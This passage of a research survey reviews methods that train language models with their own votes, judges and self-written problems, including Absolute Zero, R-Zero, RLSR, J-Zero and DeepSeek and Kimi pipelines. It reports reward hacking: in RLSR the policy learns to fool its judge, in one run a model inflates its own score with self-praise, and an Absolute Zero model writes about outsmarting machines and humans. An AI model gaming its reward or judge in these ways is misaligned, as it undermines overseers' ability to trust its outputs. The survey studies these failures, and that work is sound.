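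Regrouping cannot fix a majority that is wrong to begin with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong and errors that occur because a small sample happens to favor a less likely answer. Larger samples fix only the second kind. If a model choosing between two answers is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins the majority vote 35% of the time with three responses but only 21% of the time with fifteen. In general, nobody can tell a confident wrong majority from a right one without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the sampling error, by training more cautiously where the vote was close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

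*Co-RL* trains two models side by side and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. Models from different families share fewer mistakes, so one can correct the other, and their accuracy rose in runs where TTRL collapsed. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the gains over the starting models were 3.0% to 7.9%. Each model's reward comes from outside the model, but the answers aren't checked for correctness, so if both models make the same mistake, both earn the reward.

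*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) brings back a check on the model's answers by running code. A language model turns each response's calculations into a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and a response whose answer matches the program's output counts for more than one vote. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% with TTRL. On MATH-500 it scored 74.6%, compared with 73.0%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

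The program follows the response's reasoning, so it catches bad arithmetic more easily than a misread question. In the restaurant problem, a program that also left out the appetizer would return 96 and confirm the wrong answer.

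## Models that write their own questions or choose their own scores

Majority votes and confidence rewards remove the need for an answer key, but people still supply the questions. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, another model wrote new questions, but the researchers still wrote the scoring prompt. In 2025, several teams had models write their own training problems. An experiment in October 2026 also removed the grading criteria.

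### Absolute Zero: inventing problems that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write and solve coding problems, while a Python interpreter supplied the correct answers. They doubted that human experts could keep producing enough good problems, and thought a model that had surpassed people might learn little from problems people set.

Each problem is built from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program squares a number, the input is 3 and the output is 9. The model can practice three kinds of reasoning on it:

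- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. The interpreter runs the program on whatever the solver proposes, so −3 is as good an answer as 3.
- Induction: the solver sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes a program. The program must also work on the hidden half, so listing the visible cases isn't enough.

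Each training step works as follows:

1. As proposer, the model reads some of its earlier problems and writes a different one. For induction, it takes a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a description.
2. The interpreter runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use restricted packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. As solver, the model attempts the problems, and the interpreter checks its answers.
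4. Both roles earn rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the one set of weights they share.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. For a valid problem, the proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

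If the solver tries a problem eight times, the proposer gets a reward of 0.875 when one attempt succeeds, 0.5 when four do, and zero when all or none do. The reward is therefore highest for problems the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty.

The table compares models trained this way with models trained on problems that people collected. The coding score is an average over three benchmarks, the mathematics score is an average over six, and the last column is the mean of those two scores.

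| Starting model and training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| 8,500 collected math problems | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| 57,000 collected math problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Self-written coding problems | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| 22,000 collected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
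| 484,000 collected math and coding problems | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Self-written coding problems | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their Coder model scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the 48.6 of the best earlier model of this kind. But the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When both started from the general version, the 57,000 collected problems worked better than the self-written ones. The self-written problems came close, though, even though none of them involved mathematics.

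Larger models gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Coder model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from abilities the models already had, because Qwen models can gain on such tests even from random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from self-written problems and 4.5 from collected ones.

The Llama model also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". In their example, the model wrote while designing a problem that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The proposer earns reward for problems the solver usually gets wrong, so this may be an exaggerated statement of the task rather than a separate goal. But neither the proposer's nor the solver's reward depends on the content of the reasoning,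 so training had no direct way to discourage it. Zhao and colleagues call for further work on training that takes safety into account.

### R-Zero: agreement in place of the interpreter

An interpreter can check answers only to problems that someone can write as a program. R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues released later in 2025, replaces the interpreter with a majority vote. It trains two copies of a pretrained model in turn. One copy, the challenger, writes questions. The other, the solver, answers each question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one, as in TTRL.

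The challenger earns most when the solver is least certain. If $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the challenger's basic reward is $1 - 2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$. With eight answers, it earns 1 if four match, 0.5 if six match and 0 if all eight match. In Absolute Zero, a problem solved once in eight tries would have earned more than one solved four times. R-Zero also penalizes repetitive questions and checks each question's format, according to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). Without the repetition penalty, a challenger could keep writing versions of one high-reward question.

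The challenger's reward favors questions on which the solver's answers disagree, but a majority vote is less reliable on those questions. The challenger therefore learns to write questions whose labels are more likely to be wrong. Absolute Zero doesn't have this problem because its interpreter returns the right output however hard the problem is.

Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and measured the model's average score on tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The score rose from 44.9 to 49.6, but peaked after two rounds and then fell. Worsening labels would explain the decline, although the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

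### RLSR: a model that marks its own integrals

A language model can also check an answer by reading it. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B judge its own solutions, a method also known as RLSR (reinforcement learning from self-reward). The method relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 7 × 3 − 2 equals 19 takes only simple arithmetic.

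The judge was the original model, and it stayed fixed while the policy trained. It replied only "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers showed it just the final answer, so the policy couldn't influence it with explanations.

Even so, the policy learned to fool the judge under three of the four judging prompts. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers, and its rewards no longer matched whether answers were correct. The policy did not learn to fool the judge under the fourth and most explicit prompt, and it improved by about 20%, as much as a policy trained with a program that checked the answers.

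That result still depended on an answer check, although the check was not part of the reward. Simonds and colleagues had repeatedly revised the judge's prompt so that the judge would accept fewer wrong answers, and they used a program to measure how well each version worked.

In the main experiment, the model also wrote its own training problems, generating 9,000 variants of questions from the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. After training, it scored 43% on that exam, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%.

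That lead means little, because the exam has only 20 questions and one point is worth a fifth of a question. The model also trained on variants of the exam, so the result is weaker evidence that it can solve integrals in general. Simpler integrals with known solutions provide some support, because the policy improved on them even though the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers at rates of about 10% each.

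The exam score eventually leveled off, probably because the judge never changed. In another run, GPT-4o judged a different model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on DeepSeek's output. That model's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. A judge can therefore help train a policy that is better than the judge at solving the problems. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether policies will get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at detecting it.

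### J-Zero: training a judge for open-ended tasks

Votes and interpreters don't work for business letters or personal advice, which have no single correct answer. J-Zero, from August 2026, adds a judge that scores each response between 0 and 1. Each round trains three models in turn:

1. The challenger learns to write tasks on which the solver scores poorly. Its reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty that grows with the share of similar tasks in the batch. A badly formatted task earns −1, less the same penalty.
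2. The challenger writes a larger set of tasks, and the system keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most. The solver then trains on them, with the judge's score as its reward.
3. The judge trains on pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss from ordinary RLHF.

Chu and colleagues label the winner in each of those pairs according to how the system produced the two responses. If the judge chose the winners instead, training could strengthen its existing biases. In one kind of pair, the winner is the solver's response and the loser is the challenger's response to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other kind, the challenger divides a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the answers. The combined response is labeled the winner over the solver's ordinary response.

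At first, the second rule was wrong more often than right. When Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the responses, it preferred the combined one only 21.1% of the time in the first round. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, as the solver became good enough at the smaller tasks. The first rule started at 87.9% and fell to about 66% as the tasks got harder. Zeng and colleagues' fixed rule for rewritten answers had a similar weakness.

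The table gives average benchmark scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The frozen version of J-Zero trains the challenger and solver but leaves the judge unchanged.

| Method | Tasks with checkable results | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training the judge made the improvement last longer. With the judge frozen, progress leveled off after about three rounds, while the full method was still improving when training ended after ten. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved, from 50.7 to 58.6 on checkable tasks and from 13.2 to 23.4 on open-ended ones.

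But most of J-Zero's gain didn't require training the judge. With the judge frozen, it still achieved 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data curated by people and AI. R-Zero had no such model, so the comparison between the two methods partly measures the benefit of starting with one.

The gains on open-ended tasks were also uneven. About two-thirds of the improvement in the 4-billion-parameter model's average came from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, its score rose only from 0.9 to 2.2.

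*SERL* (2025) has one model write several answers to an instruction and compare them in pairs, so it needs no outside judge. The comparisons produce a ranking, which sets the reward for each answer. Each judgment also earns a reward for being consistent with that ranking. This training raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.4% to 59.9%. As with CREAM, though, checking for consistency can't reveal a bias that most of the comparisons share.

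### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means nobody supplies a set of training questions or answers. This is stricter than the "zero-label" training of Wang and colleagues, who still take the questions from a dataset. Both terms leave out whatever else the model has learned from.

The largest omission is pretraining. In Absolute Zero, the Coder model began 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Both practiced on the same three kinds of problems, so the Coder model probably improved more because it started with more coding knowledge.

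Some of the models have also had instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. These models start with a good deal of human guidance about how to answer. The main runs of Absolute Zero and J-Zero began from models without this tuning, but Chu and colleagues also tested J-Zero with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had it.

People also write the prompt templates that define the roles. Zhao and colleagues wrote separate templates for proposing and solving each of three kinds of problem, and listed the forbidden packages in the proposer's instructions. They provided one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, although they say the model could have started without it. The interpreter and the rules for valid problems also came from outside the model.

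Chu and colleagues used human-made benchmarks to decide when to stop training J-Zero. They ended a run when its average score on either group of tests began to fall, and kept the checkpoint from just before the decline. They did the same for R-Zero, so its reported score is from its best round. A model training on its own, without benchmarks, could not use this stopping rule.

A model that writes its own problems can learn what an unfamiliar program does by running it in an interpreter, but the interpreter can't supply a missing fact about history or medicine. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that earlier data-free methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data and tools. It keeps the split between proposer and solver but uses agents that can search for information. *LongZero* (2026) reports that other projects have extended the approach to games.

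### A model that chooses its own score

All of these methods still define success for the model, whether as a correct output, agreement with other answers or a high score from a trained judge. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) instead had Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without giving it any criteria.

Training ran for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, each used once. Most were about the model itself and included questions about AI risk, its personality and whether it had experiences. Others were moral dilemmas. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of four prompts, and Zhong followed every answer with a request for a rating. There were 30 runs with each of two wordings:

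- Grading: the request asked only what reward the model would give its response.
- Autonomy: the request first told the model that it was in reinforcement learning and could use the chance to shape itself. It then asked, "What reward do you want to give yourself from 0 to 9?"

The model's rating of its own answer became the reward for that answer. The reply containing the rating received a separate reward, which depended only on whether the rating was valid. That reply received the same reward for a rating of 2 as for a 9, so training never directly rewarded the model for rating itself highly.

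High ratings still mattered, because they determined which answers training reinforced. Suppose the model gives four of its 16 answers a 9 and the other twelve a 7. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, training reinforces the four and makes the twelve less likely, even though 7 is fairly high. Training thus favors whatever kind of answer the model rates above the alternatives.

The model can still raise its score indirectly, because it reads its answer before rating it and may give a higher number to an answer that praises itself. In one run, it learned to write, "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." This is reward hacking if the rating was meant to measure quality, but Zhong never told the model what the rating should measure.

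The model already gave its own answers high scores before training. When Zhong asked it to grade 248 of them, it gave a single number in only 71 cases, and 42 of those were 9s. So many ratings at the top of the scale left little room to distinguish between good answers.

The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet all 60 ended up somewhat different. Some models wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced nonsensical strings of hyphenated words. The runs probably diverged because each update changed both the answers and the model that rated them, which amplified small chance differences in the early ratings.

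Every 50 steps, Zhong tested the models on 62 prompts outside the training set. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, some versions claimed other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. Each version's answers were largely consistent, so many of these identities were more than isolated slips.

The models' claims about feelings also changed. The original model always said no when asked whether it had feelings, was conscious or was suffering. Many of the trained versions claimed to have feelings or be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering. However, many versions had also become prone to answering yes to any question, so Zhong also reported the results without the versions that did this excessively.

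Removing them makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the remaining claims reliable. Versions of the same starting model described themselves very differently, so a version's claim to have feelings is weak evidence that it has any. Zhong thinks a model this small probably has no interests that matter morally, but adds that people still don't understand the question well.

Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and says most of the design choices went untested. Larger models, or models trained on ordinary requests instead of questions about themselves, may behave differently. It is also unclear how much the model's own ratings contributed to the drift, since random rewards can change a model's behavior too. Repeating the runs with random numbers in place of the ratings would help separate the two effects.

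## What released models use

The evidence on released models comes from their developers' own accounts, which vary widely in detail. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, both describe training in which a model judges its own responses. They use this for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and use outside checks for mathematics and code.

### DeepSeek-V3: votes on open-ended answers

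DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the source of the reward depends on the question:

1. If fixed rules can check the answer, a program does so. The model puts its answer to a math problem in a box where the program can find it, and test cases check its code.
2. If there is a reference answer but correct responses may word it differently, a reward model decides whether a response matches.
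3. If there is no reference answer, the reward model scores the response from the question and the response alone.
4. On open-ended questions, V3 also votes on the quality of responses itself. DeepSeek describes this as the Constitutional AI approach and says that adding written principles steers the model toward them.

The votes in V3 are verdicts about a response, so the method also works for a poem or an essay, unlike the majority vote in TTRL, which counted matching final answers.

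The reward model in the second and third cases is closely related to the policy, since it started from V3's own fine-tuned checkpoints. Its preference data included the reasoning behind each reward, which DeepSeek added to reduce reward hacking. Earlier in the process, an older DeepSeek model wrote the fine-tuning examples for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them.

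DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench. V3 was right 87.0% of the time with a single judgment and 89.6% with a majority of six, while the best Claude model in the comparison scored 88.7%. Voting helped most on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%. If V3's mistakes had been independent across votes, a majority of six would have been right about 97% of the time. Most mistakes must therefore have recurred from vote to vote, so more voting would not remove them.

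DeepSeek credits the self-feedback with significantly better results in subjective evaluations, but does not compare V3 with a version trained without it. V3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 70.0%, against 50.5% for its predecessor, but V3 was also a much larger model. DeepSeek's report doesn't include the principles, how the votes combine with the reward model's scores, or which checkpoint produced the votes. If that checkpoint was fixed, the method resembles Google's direct RLAIF. If it changed with the policy, the method is closer to Self-Rewarding Language Models.

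### Rubrics as rewards

Later DeepSeek and Kimi models judge open-ended responses against rubrics. Some rubrics apply to every response, but many apply to only one prompt. Lambert treats rubrics as a prompt-specific form of AI feedback.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets out four requirements for a good rubric. The rubric should draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality (including common mistakes), and give more weight to the criteria that matter most. A judge should also be able to assess each item separately, without specialist knowledge. This last requirement means that much of the expertise must come from whoever writes the rubric rather than from the judge.

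A simple way to turn a rubric into a reward is a weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user wants a polite note saying that a meeting has moved to 3:30 on Thursday. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to the right time, 3 to the right day and 2 to politeness. A polite note with the right day but the wrong time scores 0.5, while a curt note with the right time and day scores 0.8. With equal weights the two notes would tie, because each meets two of the three criteria.

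A program could check the time and the day, but a judge has to assess politeness. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) builds this division into the rubric by tagging each criterion. The tag sends the criterion either to a particular checking program, along with the expected answer, or to a judge that understands language. The model that writes the rubric is given only the checkers suited to the task, so it cannot assign a criterion to the wrong one. For example, it can use a text checker for reading text in an image, and a checker for boxes or points for locating an object.

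### Kimi K2: a critic that also learns from checkable tasks

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Kimi describes K2 as its own critic on tasks whose results nobody can check automatically, such as writing a research report. The process has four parts:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, K2 learns to judge responses from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
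2. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt.
3. Acting as critic, K2 compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking supplies the preference signal for training.
4. K2 also works on problems with checkable answers, and the results continually update the critic.

Three core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. The second rule addresses a weakness that Sun and colleagues found in SALMON, where one sentence of self-praise could mislead the reward model. Moonshot's data team wrote additional rubrics for specific kinds of instruction. The critic can weigh the rubrics against its own preferences, so part of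 the standard comes from the model.

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the judge received no correction from outside the model after the loop began. K2's critic keeps learning from tasks with known results, and Moonshot expects this to improve its judgment of subjective tasks too. That improvement is plausible for tasks that depend on sound reasoning, such as writing a research report, but results on math problems can't show whether the critic overvalues confident prose.

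Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may have this bias. The rubrics discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favor clear, single answers, so K2 may sound more certain than it should. Even a critic that applied the rubrics perfectly would still reward this overconfidence.

Self-critique was only one of K2's rewards. Programs checked whether it followed measurable instructions, such as a length limit, and a language model judged the subtler ones. Another check looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. For factual accuracy, Moonshot trained a separate judge to find claims that the supplied text didn't support. Safety training started from prompts written by people. One model turned them into more sophisticated attacks, and another judged whether K2's response was unsafe. Moonshot also set a token limit for each type of task and penalized K2 for exceeding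 it, to guard against the kind of growth in length seen in Self-Rewarding Language Models.

In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes from users. Those votes are an independent check on the finished model, but they can't show how much self-critique contributed. Moonshot's description of the method doesn't compare the results with training without self-critique.

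### Kimi K2.5: judging agents as well as answers

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends this kind of judging from conversation to agents that write code, search for information or produce documents. A program still checks the result where it can. A generative reward model, which is a language model used as a judge, adds a finer-grained assessment of qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. For a coding agent, the program's reward would be for passing the tests, and the judge's reward could depend partly on how well the code suits the user's request.

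Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the policy can't specialize in satisfying just one. This resembles the random choice of principles in Constitutional AI, which also made the reward more robust. But rubrics can still share a bias if the same judge applies them all.

Some of the outside checks give partial credit. When K2.5 counts objects in an image, its reward depends on how far its count is from the true number. When it reads text, its reward depends on how many edits its version needs to match the correct one. The older Kimi K2 judges visual puzzles that Moonshot generated. The description of the generative reward models leaves out whether they share weights with K2.5, so we can't tell from it whether K2.5 rewards itself in the strict sense. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a larger successor in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

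### DeepSeek-V4: one network writes and judges

DeepSeek's newer models explicitly link the policy and the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, and now trains in two stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each of several domains, such as mathematics or coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, a generative reward model evaluates the specialist's responses using rubrics. The policy network also serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its writing and its judging together.

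DeepSeek trains the model's judging directly, as *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did, but also uses some human annotations. DeepSeek says a "minimal set" of varied annotations was enough because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. The description doesn't include the number of annotations, a rubric or the criteria for giving a judgment a high reward. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust but reports no judging accuracy alongside that claim. Figures comparable to V3's RewardBench scores would make the claim easier to assess.

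In the second stage, more than ten specialists teach a single student, which becomes the final model. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of the specialists. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is the specialist's weight. In RLHF, this divergence was only a penalty. Here it is the whole objective, and the specialists replace the reference model. The loss contains no score for the quality of a response, so a specialist's mistaken preferences can pass to the student along with its skills.

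This distillation replaced the final stage of DeepSeek's earlier pipeline, reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Self-judgment therefore affects the released V4 model indirectly, through specialist models that judged their own outputs.

The table summarizes the external anchors for the three models with the clearest accounts of self-judgment. The descriptions of these rewards don't explain how the developers decided when to stop training.

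| Place | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Drawn from several domains | Collected, human-written and synthetic | Chosen for each specialist's domain |
| Standard | Written principles | Rubrics, with room for the model's own preferences | Rubrics |
| Labels | Preference data and human-checked examples | Preference data | A small set of human annotations |
| Answer check | Rules and test cases | Rules, test cases and known answers | Rules and test cases |
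| Judge | V3 and a reward model built from it | K2, with separate judges for some tasks | The specialist being trained |

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels. On the first level, people judge each response. On the second, reusable evaluators apply standards that come from people. The third removes human evaluation from the reward, the fourth has models generate their own tasks, and the fifth is an ideal loop in which models, rewards and tasks develop together. The self-judging in these three models fits the second level best, because the models judge the responses but people supplied much of the standard and some of the examples from which the models learned to judge.

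### OpenAI and Anthropic: longer written standards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described training models against written standards much longer than a rubric. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, uses a safety specification as the standard. The model first answers prompts that include relevant parts of the specification, reasoning about how they apply. A judge model that is also given the specification selects good responses. OpenAI then trains the model on these responses with the specification removed from the prompt, much as Self-Align did with its principles.

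During reinforcement learning, the judge scores new responses against the specification without access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning to avoid rewarding the model for writing thoughts that merely look good to the judge. The safety training needs no human-written answers, but people still write the specification and the judge is a separate model, so the method is AI feedback rather than self-reward.

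Claude has a larger part in producing its training data under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. This long document, which explains why Anthropic wants certain behavior, replaced a list of separate principles. Claude uses it to write training conversations and responses that follow it, and to rank possible responses. In its account, Anthropic doesn't specify which version of Claude ranks the responses for which model, or how the rankings affect the reward, so it's unclear whether Claude is rewarding itself or learning from an earlier model's judgments.

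## What each method kept outside the model, and what removal cost

The table compares the main methods, with InstructGPT as a starting point. "Human" means people wrote, labeled, chose or set the item. "Self" means the model being trained, or a copy of it, supplied it. "None" means the method has no such part.

| Method | Prompts | Standard | Labels | Answer check | Judge's weights | Stopping rule |
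|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | human | human | human | none | other model | human |
| STaR | human | human | none | program, with human answers | none | human |
| OpenAI's critique models | human | human | human | none | none | human |
| Self-Refine (no training) | human | human | self | none | self | self, human |
| Constitutional AI | human, other model | human | human for helpfulness, other model for harm | none | other model | human |
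| Google's RLAIF | human | human | other model | none | other model | human, other model |
| Strict direct RLAIF | human | human | self | none | self, frozen | human, other model |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | other model | human | human at first, then self | none | self | human, other model |
| TTRL | human | human | self | none | self | human |
| Intuitor | human | human | self | none | self | human |
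| Absolute Zero | self | human | none | program | none | human |
| R-Zero | self | human | self | none | self | human |
| J-Zero | self | human, other model | human, other model, program | none | other model | human |
| Self-chosen scores (Zhong) | human | self | self | none | self | human |

### The order of removal

Reasoning methods first stopped using human judgments of individual responses, because they could check responses against known answers instead. STaR was already doing this in 2022. TTRL then replaced the known answers with majority votes among the model's own answers, and R-Zero also replaced human-written questions with model-written ones. Absolute Zero writes its own questions too, but it still uses a separate program to find the right answers.

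Helpfulness and harmlessness have no answer key, so researchers removed the human labels in stages. Constitutional AI replaced the labels for harm, Google's RLAIF also replaced those for helpfulness, and Self-Rewarding Language Models replaced the separate judge. People still wrote the standard for all three, because a judge without an answer key needs criteria. Only Zhong's experiment removed the written standard, and its runs diverged from one another.

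Some methods removed an outside check from training but still used it elsewhere. Google's researchers kept human labels out of RLAIF's training but used some to choose the labeler's prompt, and RLSR used an answer-checking program to arrive at the wording of its judging prompt. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong and colleagues relied on DeepSeek-R1 as well as an answer key. They first trained their model on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and they added the same solutions to the fine-tuning data in every round to prevent collapse.

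The five levels that Yang and colleagues propose count only what people have to keep supplying while a model trains, not the human knowledge already built into its data, tools and judges. A seed set or a carefully chosen prompt therefore doesn't count, although everything the model learns later may depend on it. Bai and colleagues' longer-term aim was to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove people. They pointed out that a constitution contains so little information that people have time to study it closely.

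### Which methods built on which

The papers' citations document only part of the apparent line of descent between these methods. Bai and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues' work on critiques, in one place when suggesting that future models might learn to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate a response. They also cite *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, the PaLM paper on majority votes, but not STaR. The related-work section of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* discusses Constitutional AI, RLAIF and ReST (the forerunner of ReST-EM), but doesn't mention STaR or Self-Refine. A team may have known about a paper it didn't cite, but the citations give no evidence that the paper influenced its work.

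*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later described STaR, Self-Refine and Self-Rewarding Language Models as versions of one procedure, in which a model writes several responses, verifies them itself, and is trained on the best. Only Self-Rewarding Language Models fits this description well, because STaR checks its answers against an answer key and Self-Refine doesn't train the model.

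*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) lists Constitutional AI among methods that work without external feedback, although it uses human-written principles and human labels for helpfulness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces a lineage from STaR through ReST-EM and SPIN to Self-Rewarding Language Models. The link from STaR to ReST-EM has some support, since the ReST-EM team tried STaR's rationalization before dropping it. But SPIN and Self-Rewarding Language Models appeared in the same month, so one is unlikely to have developed from the other.

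### When judging is easier than answering

A model's own verdicts can't add information that the model lacks. Any gain has to come from knowledge that it has but doesn't use when it answers. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the responses, $g$ is the model that judges them, and $J$ is their average quality. The judge's score is $\hat u_g$, and $w$ turns it into a weight, such as 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The writer's responses after that weighting are written $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. When a model judges itself, $f$ and $g$ are the same.

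Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gap is 20 points. If the judge accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from pretrained models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On trivia, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly. But filtering answers by the model's own judgments raised accuracy by less than one point for every Qwen-2 model, because a model that never learned a fact is no better able to recognize it than to state it.

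On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were right. For models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, accepted solutions were right about as often as solutions overall, although checking a finished grid should be easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suspect that even checking takes more reasoning than these smaller models could manage.

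Training also shrinks the gap. On grade-school math, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had almost no gap left after two or three rounds, and size made little difference. Over those rounds, the smallest model became more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many.

The two smaller models also improved by more than their gap in the first round. The extra improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format, which would have looked like better mathematics in a simple before-and-after comparison.

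### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean training that moves probability toward the responses a model already rates highly. The simplest rating is the log-probability of the whole response. Rewarding a model with this rating can change its output, because a model can give a response a high probability and still fail to produce it.

Suppose a response starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. A has two equally likely continuations, so each full response starting with A has a probability of 30%. B has only one continuation, so that response is the most probable, at 40%. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the most probable response. If a single response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

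The effect on the policy follows from the exact solution for RLHF's best policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Let the old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the reference, and let the reward be $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)$. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, and

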